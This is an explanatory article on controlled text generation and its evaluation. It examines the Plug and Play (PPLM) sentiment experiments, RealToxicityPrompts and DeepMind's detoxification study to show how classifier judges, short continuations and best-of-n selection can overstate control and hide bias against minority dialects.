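# Testing controlled text generation: why short continuations are weak evidence of control, and what better evaluations would require

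## How controlled generation works and how it is usually tested

Controlled text generation is a branch of natural language processing that aims to give a language model's output a chosen property, called an attribute. Typical attributes are positive sentiment, a topic such as sport, a formal style, or non-toxicity, meaning the absence of insults and abuse. A control method is any procedure that pushes the model towards an attribute, from retraining the whole network to adding one sentence of instructions. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that the text must both meet the condition and stay fluent, helpful and varied. To illustrate the second requirement, they give an on-topic but ungrammatical reply to a request for advice on growing tomatoes: "Tomatoes need sun water good grow."

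Much of the published evidence that control methods work comes from short continuations. The model adds a few dozen tokens to a brief opening such as "The potato", and an automatic classifier then labels the result as having the target attribute or not.

### Continuing a prompt one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the draw produces a special end marker or when the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text x, made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of the probabilities at each step (the vertical bar reads "given"):

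p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Sampling adds chance to the choice of every token. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" A well-trained model puts most of the probability on Canberra but leaves some on Sydney, Melbourne and other cities, so a random draw will sometimes produce a wrong answer. Always taking the most likely token avoids this but tends to produce repetitive text. Many experiments compromise by drawing at random from only the k most likely tokens, which is called top-k sampling.

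The same prompt gives different text on different runs, so a method is measured by its control success rate, which is the share of its outputs that a classifier, another language model or human raters judge to have the requested attribute. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early word can change all the text that follows.

### What it means to control an attribute

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, write the goal as a single formula:

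p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x)

Here x is a text and a is the attribute. p(x) is the probability that the model produces x without any control. p(a|x) is the probability that x has the attribute, which an attribute classifier estimates in practice. p(x|a) is the probability that a perfectly controlled model would produce x. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, one rescales the results to add up to one.

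Suppose that a model could continue "The potato" in only three ways, and that the attribute is positive sentiment. The numbers are invented.

| Continuation | p(x) | p(a\|x) | Product | p(x\|a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows underground | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| tasted wonderful | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| had gone off | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The positive continuation rises from 10% to 53%. The neutral one still has 41% because its original probability was so high. Many methods therefore add a strength setting that gives the classifier's term more weight. Squaring that term in the example would raise "tasted wonderful" to about 92%. Some published settings use much larger exponents. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs a method named Air-Decoding with an exponent of 140 on the attribute term when the target is a sentiment. Larger exponents reduce the relative influence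 of p(x), the part of the formula that keeps the text looking like ordinary language.

The products in the table add up to 0.17, the share of uncontrolled output that would have been positive anyway. The simplest control method is to generate freely and keep only the outputs that have the desired attribute. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, note that this works in principle but can be very inefficient. When the attribute is rare, nearly every sample is discarded.

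### The main families of method

Conditional training builds the attribute into the model. Keskar and colleagues trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text that began with a "control code", a label for its source or style. Given the opening "A knife" and the code "Reviews", the model produced a product review with a rating of 4.0. With the code "Horror", it produced a scene with a scream and a weeping spider. Developers can also retrain an existing model on examples of the attribute, or use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that have it. According to *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), retraining for each new attribute is expensive and risks damaging the model's general fluency and diversity.

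Another family of methods leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters its next-token probabilities. Yang and Klein apply the formula above at every step. For each of the 200 most likely next tokens, a small classifier estimates whether the finished text will have the attribute if that token comes next. The program multiplies this estimate by the model's own probability for the token, rescales the results, and samples the next token. In their example, the attribute is formality, and the method picks "prefer" when "want" is also a candidate. A classifier used inside the control method like this is a guiding classifier. Other methods in the family use language models as guides. DExperts, described in *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), favours tokens that are likely under an "expert" model and unlikely under an "anti-expert".

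Steering vectors act earlier, on the activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) briefly describes the usual methods. The simplest is to run two contrasting prompts through the model, subtract one set of activations from the other, and add the difference back during generation. Another is to average the differences over many such pairs. Plug and Play also changes activations, but it computes a new adjustment at each token from the guiding classifier's gradients.

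Instructions are another way to control generation. For a model without chat training, the instruction may be just a label in front of the text, such as the "Very positive:" that Yang and colleagues use. A chat model can take a full request in ordinary language.

As of 2026, developers control language models mainly through training and instructions. AI companies train their models to follow instructions, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the intended result as a chain of command that includes the company's written rules for model behaviour and the applicable instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Developers who build products on these models then write prompts, which *Instruction Capacity* (2026) calls the main means of programming the behaviour of language models. The best figures come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025),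 a study of 20 deployed agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) conducted between April and November 2025. In 70% of the cases, the development team prompted an off-the-shelf model without tuning its weights, and 17 of the 20 used closed-source models, whose activations outside developers usually cannot access. The sample leans towards the researchers' own networks of contacts, and they warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence.

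Systems still need to be tested for attributes. A company that instructs its customer-service bot to stay friendly and never insult anyone is asking for positive sentiment and non-toxicity, and someone has to measure how often the bot's replies have them. The same kind of test applies to any control method. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) scored two prompted chat models with the same attribute classifiers as ten systems built specially for control.

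### The usual test

The test begins with a fixed list of short prompts. Dathathri and colleagues used 15 openings for sentiment, among them "The potato", "The painting" and "The country", and 20 for topics. Other researchers adopted these lists. Six years later, Yang and colleagues still used the 15 sentiment openings, generating 100 texts from each, or 1,500 in total.

Yang and colleagues, who test longer texts themselves, report that evaluations of prefix-based methods (those that put a control signal in front of the prompt) have typically capped the generated text at 20 to 50 tokens. That is one or two sentences, perhaps three.

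A scoring classifier, which measures success after generation rather than guiding it, then labels every text. According to Liang and colleagues, a common way to obtain one is to train a general-purpose network such as BERT on a labelled collection such as IMDB film reviews. If it labels 1,350 of 1,500 texts as positive, the control success rate is 90% according to that classifier. The choice of classifier varies from paper to paper. Lorandi and Belz compare three papers on sentiment control, and no two share both the source of the prompts and the classifier.

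Perplexity serves as the measure of fluency. A second language model reads the generated text and computes how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (1/p₁ · 1/p₂ · … · 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product in the brackets is 2 · 4 · 8 = 64, and its cube root is 4. On average, the second model was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means that text is predictable, though researchers treat it as a sign of fluency. In Yang and Klein's experiment on completing rhymed couplets, the unmodified GPT-2 had an average perplexity of 44.3, while Shakespeare's lines averaged 333.8 because the scoring model was built for modern English. Lorandi and Belz instead use SLOR, a score that corrects for how common the individual words are.

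Dist-n measures diversity. Li, Galley and colleagues introduced it in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) while working on chatbots that replied "I don't know" to almost anything. Dist-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The sentence "the soup was good and the soup was hot" has nine words, six of them different, so its Dist-1 is 6/9, or 0.67. Dist-2 counts different pairs of neighbouring words instead, and the sentence has six different pairs out of eight. Li and colleagues divide by the number of words, which gives 0.67 again, whereas Liang and colleagues divide by the number of pairs, which gives 0.75.

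Testers usually pool all the texts for one attribute before computing Dist-n. A larger pool tends to score lower because it repeats more words. Dathathri and colleagues note that one of their own baselines scored higher partly because they had sampled fewer texts from it.

Some papers add human ratings of fluency or of the attribute. The automatic tests are inexpensive, and anyone can repeat them with a new method in an afternoon, which is largely why researchers still use them.

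### From a passed test to a claim about use

A method passes when its control success rate is high while perplexity and Dist-n stay close to those of the uncontrolled model. It is tempting to conclude that the method can control the model in open-ended use, where users and not testers decide the prompts, the length and the number of turns. The conclusion follows only with the help of four premises:

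1. The prompts in the test represent the prompts that people really write.
2. Success at the tested length carries over to longer text.
3. The judge is right about these texts.
4. Nothing important was lost when the method imposed the attribute.

Seven studies, including the 2019 Plug and Play experiment, each test one or more of these premises. The weaker claim that one method beats another on the same test requires only that the test's errors favour neither method.

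Bland prompts such as "The potato" carry no strong sentiment, so any sentiment in the continuation probably comes from the control method, and a shared list of prompts lets papers compare their results. But these prompts also do nothing to make the target attribute less likely. If the prompt is an angry customer's message about a lost parcel, cheerful text is much less likely to begin with, so in the formula p(x) is low for the continuations where p(a|x) is high.

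A fifty-token continuation is too short to show whether control will last or weaken in a longer text. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a text that starts out positive may stay positive. But the control signal may also weaken as the model's own words accumulate. Li and colleagues described a similar effect in 2015 in an older type of network, where the original message had less influence on the reply as the reply grew longer.

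The premise about the judge is easy to overlook because scoring classifiers have high reported accuracy. The sentiment classifier that Yang and colleagues use reached 98.53% on a test set of human-written Yelp reviews of businesses. That figure does not cover machine-written sentences about potatoes, especially those that a control method has pushed towards whatever a similar classifier labels as positive.

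Perplexity and Dist-n are meant to detect losses in quality, and they do detect some, such as broken grammar or endless repetition. They do not measure whether a reply is relevant, true or useful. Liang and colleagues give the example of a model that replies to "His child is really stupid" with "I can't answer." The reply is fluent and harmless, and a toxicity classifier would accept it, but it is unhelpful. Such unrequested changes are side effects of control, and Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, count them among the reasons evaluation in this field is hard. They note that one can often check whether a text satisfies a constraint, but that it is much harder to judge this together with the text's relevance and coherence.

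## The 2019 Plug and Play experiment: 15 sentence openings and two kinds of judge

Researchers at Uber AI, Caltech and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released the Plug and Play Language Model, or PPLM, in December 2019. *PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) counts it among the first works on controlled text generation. PPLM steers a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, which is very small by the standards of 2026. The method is now mostly of historical interest, but its prompts have stayed in use longer. Liu, Wang and colleagues reused both of its lists of openings in *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models* (2022), and five of the 12 systems that Lorandi and Belz compare, including PPLM, were originally tested on them.

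The experiment also shows how much a control success rate can depend on the judge. Dathathri and colleagues had human raters and an automatic classifier score their texts for sentiment, and the two gave quite different results.

### Steering with gradients

PPLM attaches a small guiding classifier to a much larger pretrained language model. For sentiment, the classifier is a single layer with roughly a thousand parameters per attribute, which Dathathri and colleagues trained on film reviews. For topics, the guide is only a word list, and the score is the total probability that the language model gives those words as the next token.

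GPT-2 stores some of the activations from the tokens it has already processed and uses them to compute each new token. PPLM changes these stored activations. At every token, the program does the following:

1. It runs the model on the text so far and uses the guiding classifier to estimate the probability that the text has the attribute.
2. It works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the stored activations would raise that probability fastest. It then shifts the activations a small step in that direction.
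3. It computes a new next-token distribution from the shifted activations and draws a token from the ten most likely.

If H stands for the stored activations, ΔH for the total shift and g for the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH), each step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, α sets the step size and γ sets how strongly the length is normalised. In the sentiment experiment α was 0.03 and γ was 1, so every step had the same length and the gradient determined only its direction. The program took ten steps for each token.

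Dathathri and colleagues warn that this procedure, left unchecked, soon produces unrealistic text that the classifier still scores highly. In their examples, with the topic set to science and α at its usual value of 0.01, "The potato" led to a passage about health research. At 0.1, the continuation became the word "experiment" repeated over and over. "Experiment" is on the science list, so this text scores highly on the guide's measure of science writing.

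Two safeguards keep the text closer to ordinary language. The first is a penalty, added to the objective before the gradient is computed, on the KL divergence between the steered and original next-token distributions, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. The second combines the two distributions by multiplying powers of them. For sentiment, the exponent is 0.95 for the steered probability and 0.05 for the original. If steering raises a token's probability from 0.01% to 40%, the product is about 0.26, so the token loses roughly a third of its weight before rescaling. A token with a probability of 40% in both distributions would keep its full weight.

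In the last stage, the program generates ten texts, discards the most repetitive ones using their Dist scores, and keeps the one that the guiding classifier rates highest.

### The design of the test

For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues generated three positive and three negative texts from each of 15 openings, for a total of 90. The openings include "The potato", "The lake", "Once upon a time" and "The president of the country". They chose openings with no necessary link to films to test whether a guide trained on film reviews would work elsewhere. For topic, they used 20 phrases from essays, such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on", and generated three texts from each phrase for each of seven topics, for a total of 420. The paper does not state the length of the continuations, but the example commands on the project's code page generate 50 tokens.

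Dathathri and colleagues also tried a few openings that conflict with the target, such as "My dog died" with positive sentiment. PPLM produced a fond tribute to a dog now in heaven. They had to double or triple the step size for such cases. They present the results as examples and give no success rate.

To separate the effects of steering and selection, the Plug and Play experiment compared four versions of GPT-2: unmodified, with selection only, with steering only, and with both (full PPLM). It also included three other methods. The first was CTRL, the large model that Keskar and colleagues trained with control codes. The second was weighted decoding, which multiplies each next-token probability by the guiding classifier's estimate. The third was a GPT-2 that other researchers had tuned with reinforcement learning to write positive text, so it was used only in the positive half of the test.

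Nine paid annotators judged the texts in pairs, without knowing which method had produced which text. They said which of the two showed the requested sentiment more strongly, or answered "neither" or "both". Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. A separate classifier, trained on IMDB film reviews, labelled each text as positive or negative.

This was a careful design for its time. Dathathri and colleagues scored the texts with a classifier trained on a different dataset from the guiding classifier's. Using the guiding classifier itself would have measured little more than how well PPLM optimises its own objective. Both datasets consist of film reviews, however, so the two classifiers may well share some mistakes. The researchers also published the human results next to the classifier's, so anyone can compare them.

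### What the raters and the classifier found

| System | Success, human raters | Success, IMDB classifier | Fluency, human raters (1–5) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Selection only | 41.5% | 62.2% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Steering only | 39.6% | 64.4% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Full PPLM | 73.7% | 78.8% | 3.29 | 46.6 |
| Weighted decoding | 18.9% | 52.2% | 3.67 | 31.7 |
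| CTRL | 76.7% | 96.6% | 3.54 | 37.4 |
| Reinforcement-tuned GPT-2 (positive only) | 13.3% | 77.8% | 3.31 | 217.3 |

The raters and the classifier nearly agree on full PPLM, at 73.7% and 78.8%, but they differ by 33 points on unmodified GPT-2. The classifier overstates the level of control in both cases, but because it does so far more for GPT-2, it understates how much PPLM achieved. PPLM gained 26.6 points over the unmodified model according to the classifier and 54.4, about twice as much, according to the raters. Dathathri and colleagues noted that the classifier shows roughly the same pattern with smaller gaps.

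Perplexity also did not match the raters' judgments of fluency. Steering without selection lowered rated fluency from 3.54 to 2.79, the largest drop in the table, but barely changed perplexity. The reinforcement-tuned model had five times the perplexity of unmodified GPT-2, yet raters found its text only slightly less fluent.

### Why neutral text scores about 50%

Much of the disagreement over sentiment comes from neutral text, such as one of the unmodified model's continuations, which begins "The chicken is now out on the grill." A human rater can answer "neither", but the classifier has only two labels and was trained on no examples in between. According to the documentation in Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, negative reviews have a score of 4 or less out of 10 and positive reviews have 7 or more, so the labelled data contain no reviews with scores of 5 or 6.

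Suppose that the classifier calls a share q of neutral texts positive. When the target is positive, it counts that share of them as successes. When the target is negative, it counts the other share, 1 − q. If the test has equal numbers of both targets, as this one did, the average is

(q + 1 − q) / 2 = 1/2

Neutral text therefore scores 50% whichever way the classifier leans. If it also labels all the emotional texts correctly, its control success rate is

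S = h + n/2

where h is the share of texts with the requested sentiment and n is the share of neutral ones.

An uncontrolled model should score 50% on a test split evenly between positive and negative targets, because its output does not depend on the target. If the classifier labels 70% of the output positive, the model scores 70% on the positive half and 30% on the negative half, which averages to 50%. Unmodified GPT-2's 52.2% is 47 texts out of 90, two more than chance would give. Readers can easily mistake this figure for moderate success.

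The classifier's scale thus starts at about 50%, which leaves less room for improvement. Dividing each gain by the distance between the baseline and 100% adjusts for this. PPLM then achieves 56% of the possible gain according to the classifier and 67% according to the raters. The difference between the classifier and the raters is now much smaller, and ordinary labelling errors could explain it. Correcting for such errors statistically requires an estimate of how often the judge is wrong on this kind of text.

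The cancellation fails when a test has only one target, as it did for the reinforcement-tuned GPT-2. If the classifier tends to call neutral text positive, a model that writes neutral text will appear to succeed, which may have happened here. The classifier gave the model 77.8%, within a point of full PPLM's overall score. The raters gave it 13.3%, against 84.4% for the PPLM texts they compared it with. (A supplementary table gives 26.7% for the same model, still far below PPLM.) The unmodified model's classifier score on the positive half alone would show how much of the 77.8% could be due to neutral text, but Dathathri and colleagues report only the average of both halves.

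CTRL shows a milder version of the same problem. The classifier scored it 18 points above PPLM, while the raters found the two about equal. CTRL generated its texts under a control code for reviews with a rating of 5.0 or 1.0, so they probably resembled the film reviews the classifier was trained on. The classifier may be more confident about texts that look like reviews.

### How far to trust the human figures

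The raters compared texts instead of judging each one alone, so their percentages don't purely measure sentiment either. They may count a mildly cheerful text as positive beside a dull one but not beside a rave, even when they can answer "both". They only saw unmodified GPT-2's texts beside texts that had gone through selection, steering or both, so its 19.3% may be too low and the gain of 54.4 points too large.

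Full PPLM's own score was 73.7% in the comparison with the other three versions, 70.0% in the one with CTRL and 61.1% in the one with weighted decoding. Contrast with a weaker method should make PPLM look better, but its score was lowest beside weighted decoding, the weakest of the methods tested on both sentiments. Contrast alone therefore cannot explain the spread, some of which is probably noise.

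The samples were small. For a success rate p measured on N independent texts, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/N)

With p = 0.737 and N = 90, this gives 73.7% plus or minus 9.1 points, or about 65% to 83%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each opening supplied three texts per sentiment and so the texts were not fully independent. Even that larger uncertainty could not plausibly account for a gain of 54 points, so we can safely conclude that PPLM changed the sentiment of these continuations.

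The comparison with CTRL is much weaker because it used only one CTRL text for each opening and sentiment, 30 in all. CTRL's 76.7% corresponds to 23 texts, and PPLM's 70.0% in the same comparison corresponds to 21. A difference of two texts is not enough to rank the methods, and Dathathri and colleagues rightly call them comparable.

### Choosing the best of ten

For sentiment, selection mattered just as much as steering in the Plug and Play experiment. Picking the best of ten texts from unmodified GPT-2 raised the success rate, as judged by humans, from 19.3% to 41.5%. Steering without selection reached 39.6%, but the text was clearly less fluent. Combining steering and selection raised the rate to 73.7%.

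Steering alone helped much more with positive sentiment than with negative, a difference the average doesn't show. Raters found the requested sentiment in 3.7% of the unmodified model's texts when the target was positive and in 34.8% when it was negative. Steering alone raised these figures to 41.5% for positive and 37.8% for negative. Selection alone raised them to 28.1% for positive and 54.8% for negative.

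Selection can only choose from what the model produces. If each draw has a 3.7% chance of being positive, the chance that at least one of ten is positive is 1 − 0.963¹⁰, or about 31%. The 28.1% that selection achieved is close to this ceiling. For negative text, the same calculation gives a ceiling of almost 99%, and selection reached little more than half of it. The calculation is rough because some openings lead to negative text more often than others, which lowers the true ceiling. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the guiding classifier often missed texts that people would have called negative.

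Selection helps less with topics than with sentiments because topics are rarer in ordinary output. Only the human raters judged the topic texts, as no classifier scored them. They rated 11.1% of the unmodified model's texts as on the requested topic. Selection alone raised this to 15.8%, steering alone to 46.9%, and full PPLM, which combines the two, to 51.7%. The rate for full PPLM ranged from 27.2% for military topics to 69.4% for politics.

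Selection is a legitimate part of a control method, but it changes what the headline figure measures. Full PPLM generated ten sentiment texts for each one the raters saw. A developer who can generate only one text should expect a result closer to the 39.6% for steering alone. Selection also favours texts that the guiding classifier overrates, which is another reason to use a different judge for scoring.

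Picking the best of several samples is also a demanding baseline. Liu and colleagues let unmodified GPT-2 write three texts for each prompt and kept the one that a BERT classifier preferred. This scored 75.7% on the 15 sentiment openings, against 63.9% for PPLM. However, the scoring classifier was also based on BERT, so it may have shared some of the selecting classifier's errors. Some of PPLM's low scores in later comparisons may also be due to poor tuning. Dathathri and colleagues warn on their code page that the default models there differ from those in the paper, and that the best settings differ by a factor of about five. Anyone who combined the default models with the published settings would have tested a poorly tuned PPLM.

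## Detoxification measured on 20-token continuations

The Plug and Play experiment scored 90 sentiment texts, but toxicity researchers soon had a test with millions. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) released 100,000 prompts from web pages and had language models continue each one 25 times. A test that large has little sampling noise, but each continuation had at most 20 tokens, and a single classifier, Perspective API, scored them all. A year later, researchers at DeepMind also asked human raters to judge detoxified models, and found that once a model had become much less toxic, most of the classifier's highest scores were wrong.

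### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that may drive people out of a discussion. It trained the classifier on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites.

Gehman and colleagues took their sentences from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Because toxic sentences are rare, they picked 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts score above 0.5 and count as toxic.

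The test has two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Here is an invented example with two prompts and three continuations of each:

| Prompt | Scores | Highest score | Any score of 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
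| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| B | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 | No |

The expected maximum toxicity is 0.5, the average of 0.7 and 0.3. The probability of toxicity is also 0.5, although only one of the six continuations is toxic.

Both measures therefore describe something close to the worst case, and both rise with the number of attempts. If each continuation has a chance r of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 is

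1 − (1 − r)²⁵

On non-toxic prompts, unmodified GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48, which is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If all prompts were equally risky, a 2.6% chance of toxicity per continuation would produce that figure. Prompts differ, so the true average is higher, but a user who asks for one continuation probably runs a much smaller risk than 48%.

The number of continuations sampled per prompt also matters when comparing methods. PPLM had the best results of the five detoxification methods that Gehman and colleagues tried, lowering the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.88 to 0.49. However, they sampled only ten continuations per prompt for PPLM, because each took 14 seconds to generate. With 25 continuations, PPLM could have scored as high as 0.81.

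Three of the researchers also checked the Perspective classifier and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. The samples are small, but the GPT-2 figure is the relevant one for testing language models.

### Filtering and steering at DeepMind

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried three methods, separately and in combination, on a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

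The training filter deletes documents with a high Perspective score from the training data. Its strictest setting removed everything above 0.05, which left only 22% of the documents. The output filter generates up to four continuations and stops at the first one that a separate BERT classifier considers almost certainly harmless. If none qualifies, it returns the one with the lowest toxicity score. Welbl and colleagues used BERT so that Perspective would not both select and grade the outputs. The third method is PPLM, guided by a toxicity classifier.

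The table gives the probability of toxicity according to Perspective API. The columns for 100 tokens come from a later rerun with longer continuations.

| Method | Toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Toxic prompts, up to 100 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, up to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Strict training filter | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
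| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

By this measure, the two filters together nearly solved the problem. They cut the probability of toxicity from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic prompts and left it near zero on non-toxic prompts. Welbl and colleagues doubted that further reductions at this level would mean much with an imperfect classifier, so they turned to human raters.

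### What the human raters found

For each setting, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each one. High Perspective scores had become rare, so the researchers included more high-scoring texts and later weighted the ratings to compensate. Raters saw the prompt but judged only what the continuation added to it. One example in the instructions is "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses." The continuation, "in nice houses," is harmless alone but counts as toxic here because it completes an insult.

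The methods reduced toxicity on average, according to both human ratings and Perspective's automatic scores. Methods that Perspective scored as less toxic generally produced text that people also found less toxic.

Individual high scores were much less reliable. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic texts than the scores implied, and the gap widened as detoxification became stronger. Under the strongest detoxification, most were false positives. Perspective gave 0.90 to a description of a beer with fennel pollen, 0.87 to remarks on truffle oil and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons. The exact share of false positives is uncertain because so few texts scored this high. With all three methods combined, only three of the texts prepared for the raters did.

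A classifier does not have to get worse for this to happen. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. In such a dataset, a score of 0.75 means that toxic texts outnumber harmless ones by three to one among texts with that score. Suppose that the same classifier now scores the output of a model that writes one toxic text for every 99 harmless ones. The odds become

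3 × 1/99 ≈ 0.03

so only about 3% of the texts with a score of 0.75 would be toxic. The real classifier won't follow this calculation exactly on machine-written text, which differs from the comments it was trained on. But the direction is general: removing toxic texts leaves a larger share of mistakes among those the classifier still flags.

Many of the flagged texts mentioned minorities. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The figure was 4.1% for the unfiltered model's flagged continuations and 0.7% for all of its output. As a rough check, one researcher read 50 of the flagged texts and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and the rest unclear. Still, a developer could lower such a model's score further just by making it avoid the word.

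### Why 20 tokens are too few

Welbl and colleagues had two objections to the length of the test. The first is that 20 tokens, or about 15 words, often give too little context to judge toxicity. A sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it may be cut off before the condemnation. The classifier also has less context than the raters had, because it scores the continuation without the prompt (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*).

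Their other objection is that generation stops at the 20th token, even in the middle of a word. "Assessment", for example, might be cut to "ass", which can trigger the classifier. The probability of toxicity metric makes this worse because it counts a prompt as a failure if even one of its 25 continuations triggers the classifier.

To avoid both problems, Welbl and colleagues repeated the test with up to 100 tokens and deleted any unfinished sentence at the end. They describe the results as similar overall, and the large differences between methods remained, but some smaller ones did not. On toxic prompts, the output filter did better than the strict training filter at 20 tokens (0.31 against 0.41, where lower is better) but worse in the longer test (0.29 against 0.24). The training filter's score on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.17 to 0.04. Because the rerun changed both the length and the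 treatment of unfinished sentences, it can't separate the effect of missing context from that of broken words.

For toxic prompts, human and automatic scores also tended to agree more on longer text. Their rank correlation, which is high when both sets of scores put texts in nearly the same order, was low for continuations of fewer than 50 words and higher for longer ones. For non-toxic prompts, the correlation stayed about the same at every length. The shortest group includes texts more than twice as long as the standard 20-token continuation, so there is no separate figure for how well the classifier does at 20 tokens.

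A longer sample makes a text easier to judge, but it also gives the model more opportunities to fail, which is a separate problem.

### Side effects on text by and about minorities

Detoxification also made models worse at predicting ordinary language. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the loss, the natural logarithm of a model's perplexity on existing text. The 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on strictly filtered data predicted text about as well as a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data. Yet raters' scores for grammar, clarity and consistency differed from the original model's by only four percentage points or less.

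Training on filtered data worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but after training on filtered data, the loss rose more for the sentences about women. Among sentences about American ethnic groups, the loss rose most for those about Hispanic Americans, although the original model had predicted them better than those about European Americans. The loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in what researchers call White-aligned English.

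Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with other methods. They detoxified GPT-2 in four ways, including PPLM and GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on toxicity data. To compare dialects, they used pairs of non-toxic tweets that say the same thing in African-American and White-aligned English, so a difference in subject can't explain the results. They also collected tweets that mention minorities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on those that mention minorities. With GeDi, the gap between dialects depended heavily on the strength of control. Unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and with GeDi at the strongest setting tested,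 it was almost 400 times as high.

All these figures come from existing text, so Xu and colleagues also tested what the models wrote. They took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and generated 30 more tokens. Crowdworkers compared each result with a continuation by unmodified GPT-2. The detoxified models produced less toxic text, but they did worse on African-American English prompts in fluency, style and staying on topic. The drop was largest for topic, where workers preferred GeDi's continuation only half as often as they did with White-aligned prompts.

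This test also used short continuations, but that is less of a weakness here because a longer test is not needed to reveal that a model loses the topic within 30 tokens. The raters at DeepMind may have missed such differences because they judged web prompts and rated each text without the original model's version beside it.

Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the labelled comments that all four methods use. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mark it as toxic, and many abusive comments target minorities and so mention them by name. A classifier trained on these labels learns to associate both the dialect and the names with toxicity, and the control method then steers away from them. Part of the damage may simply come from training on online comments and testing on tweets, though that mismatch would not easily explain why the results differed so much between paired tweets.

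The same bias distorts the measurement. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, their original model's average toxicity probability from Perspective was 0.72 for African-American English and 0.59 for White-aligned English. Human raters put average toxicity at 0.11 and 0.10. After strict filtering of the training data, Perspective's scores fell to 0.22 and 0.14, and the raters' averages to 0.02 and 0.04. With 100 texts per setting and standard errors of up to 0.04, the human ratings can't rule out a small difference, but they don't support the large one in Perspective's scores.

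Loss can miss a bias almost completely. Suppose that an output filter rejects texts about female actors and accepts them only with probability ε. Welbl and colleagues prove that the loss on a text of n tokens then rises by at most

−(ln ε)/n

per token. If ε is one in 100 million and the text has 100 tokens, the limit is 0.18. That is about as much as strict training filtering raised the loss on the least toxic web documents, yet this system would almost never write about a female actor. A large rise in loss for one group is good evidence of harm, but a small rise does not rule it out.

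These older experiments used small models with no chat training, so their results are weak evidence of how large such effects are in current products. The cause that Xu and colleagues identify could still affect newer systems when developers use similar labels to train or select outputs.

### Changing scores and the closure of Perspective API

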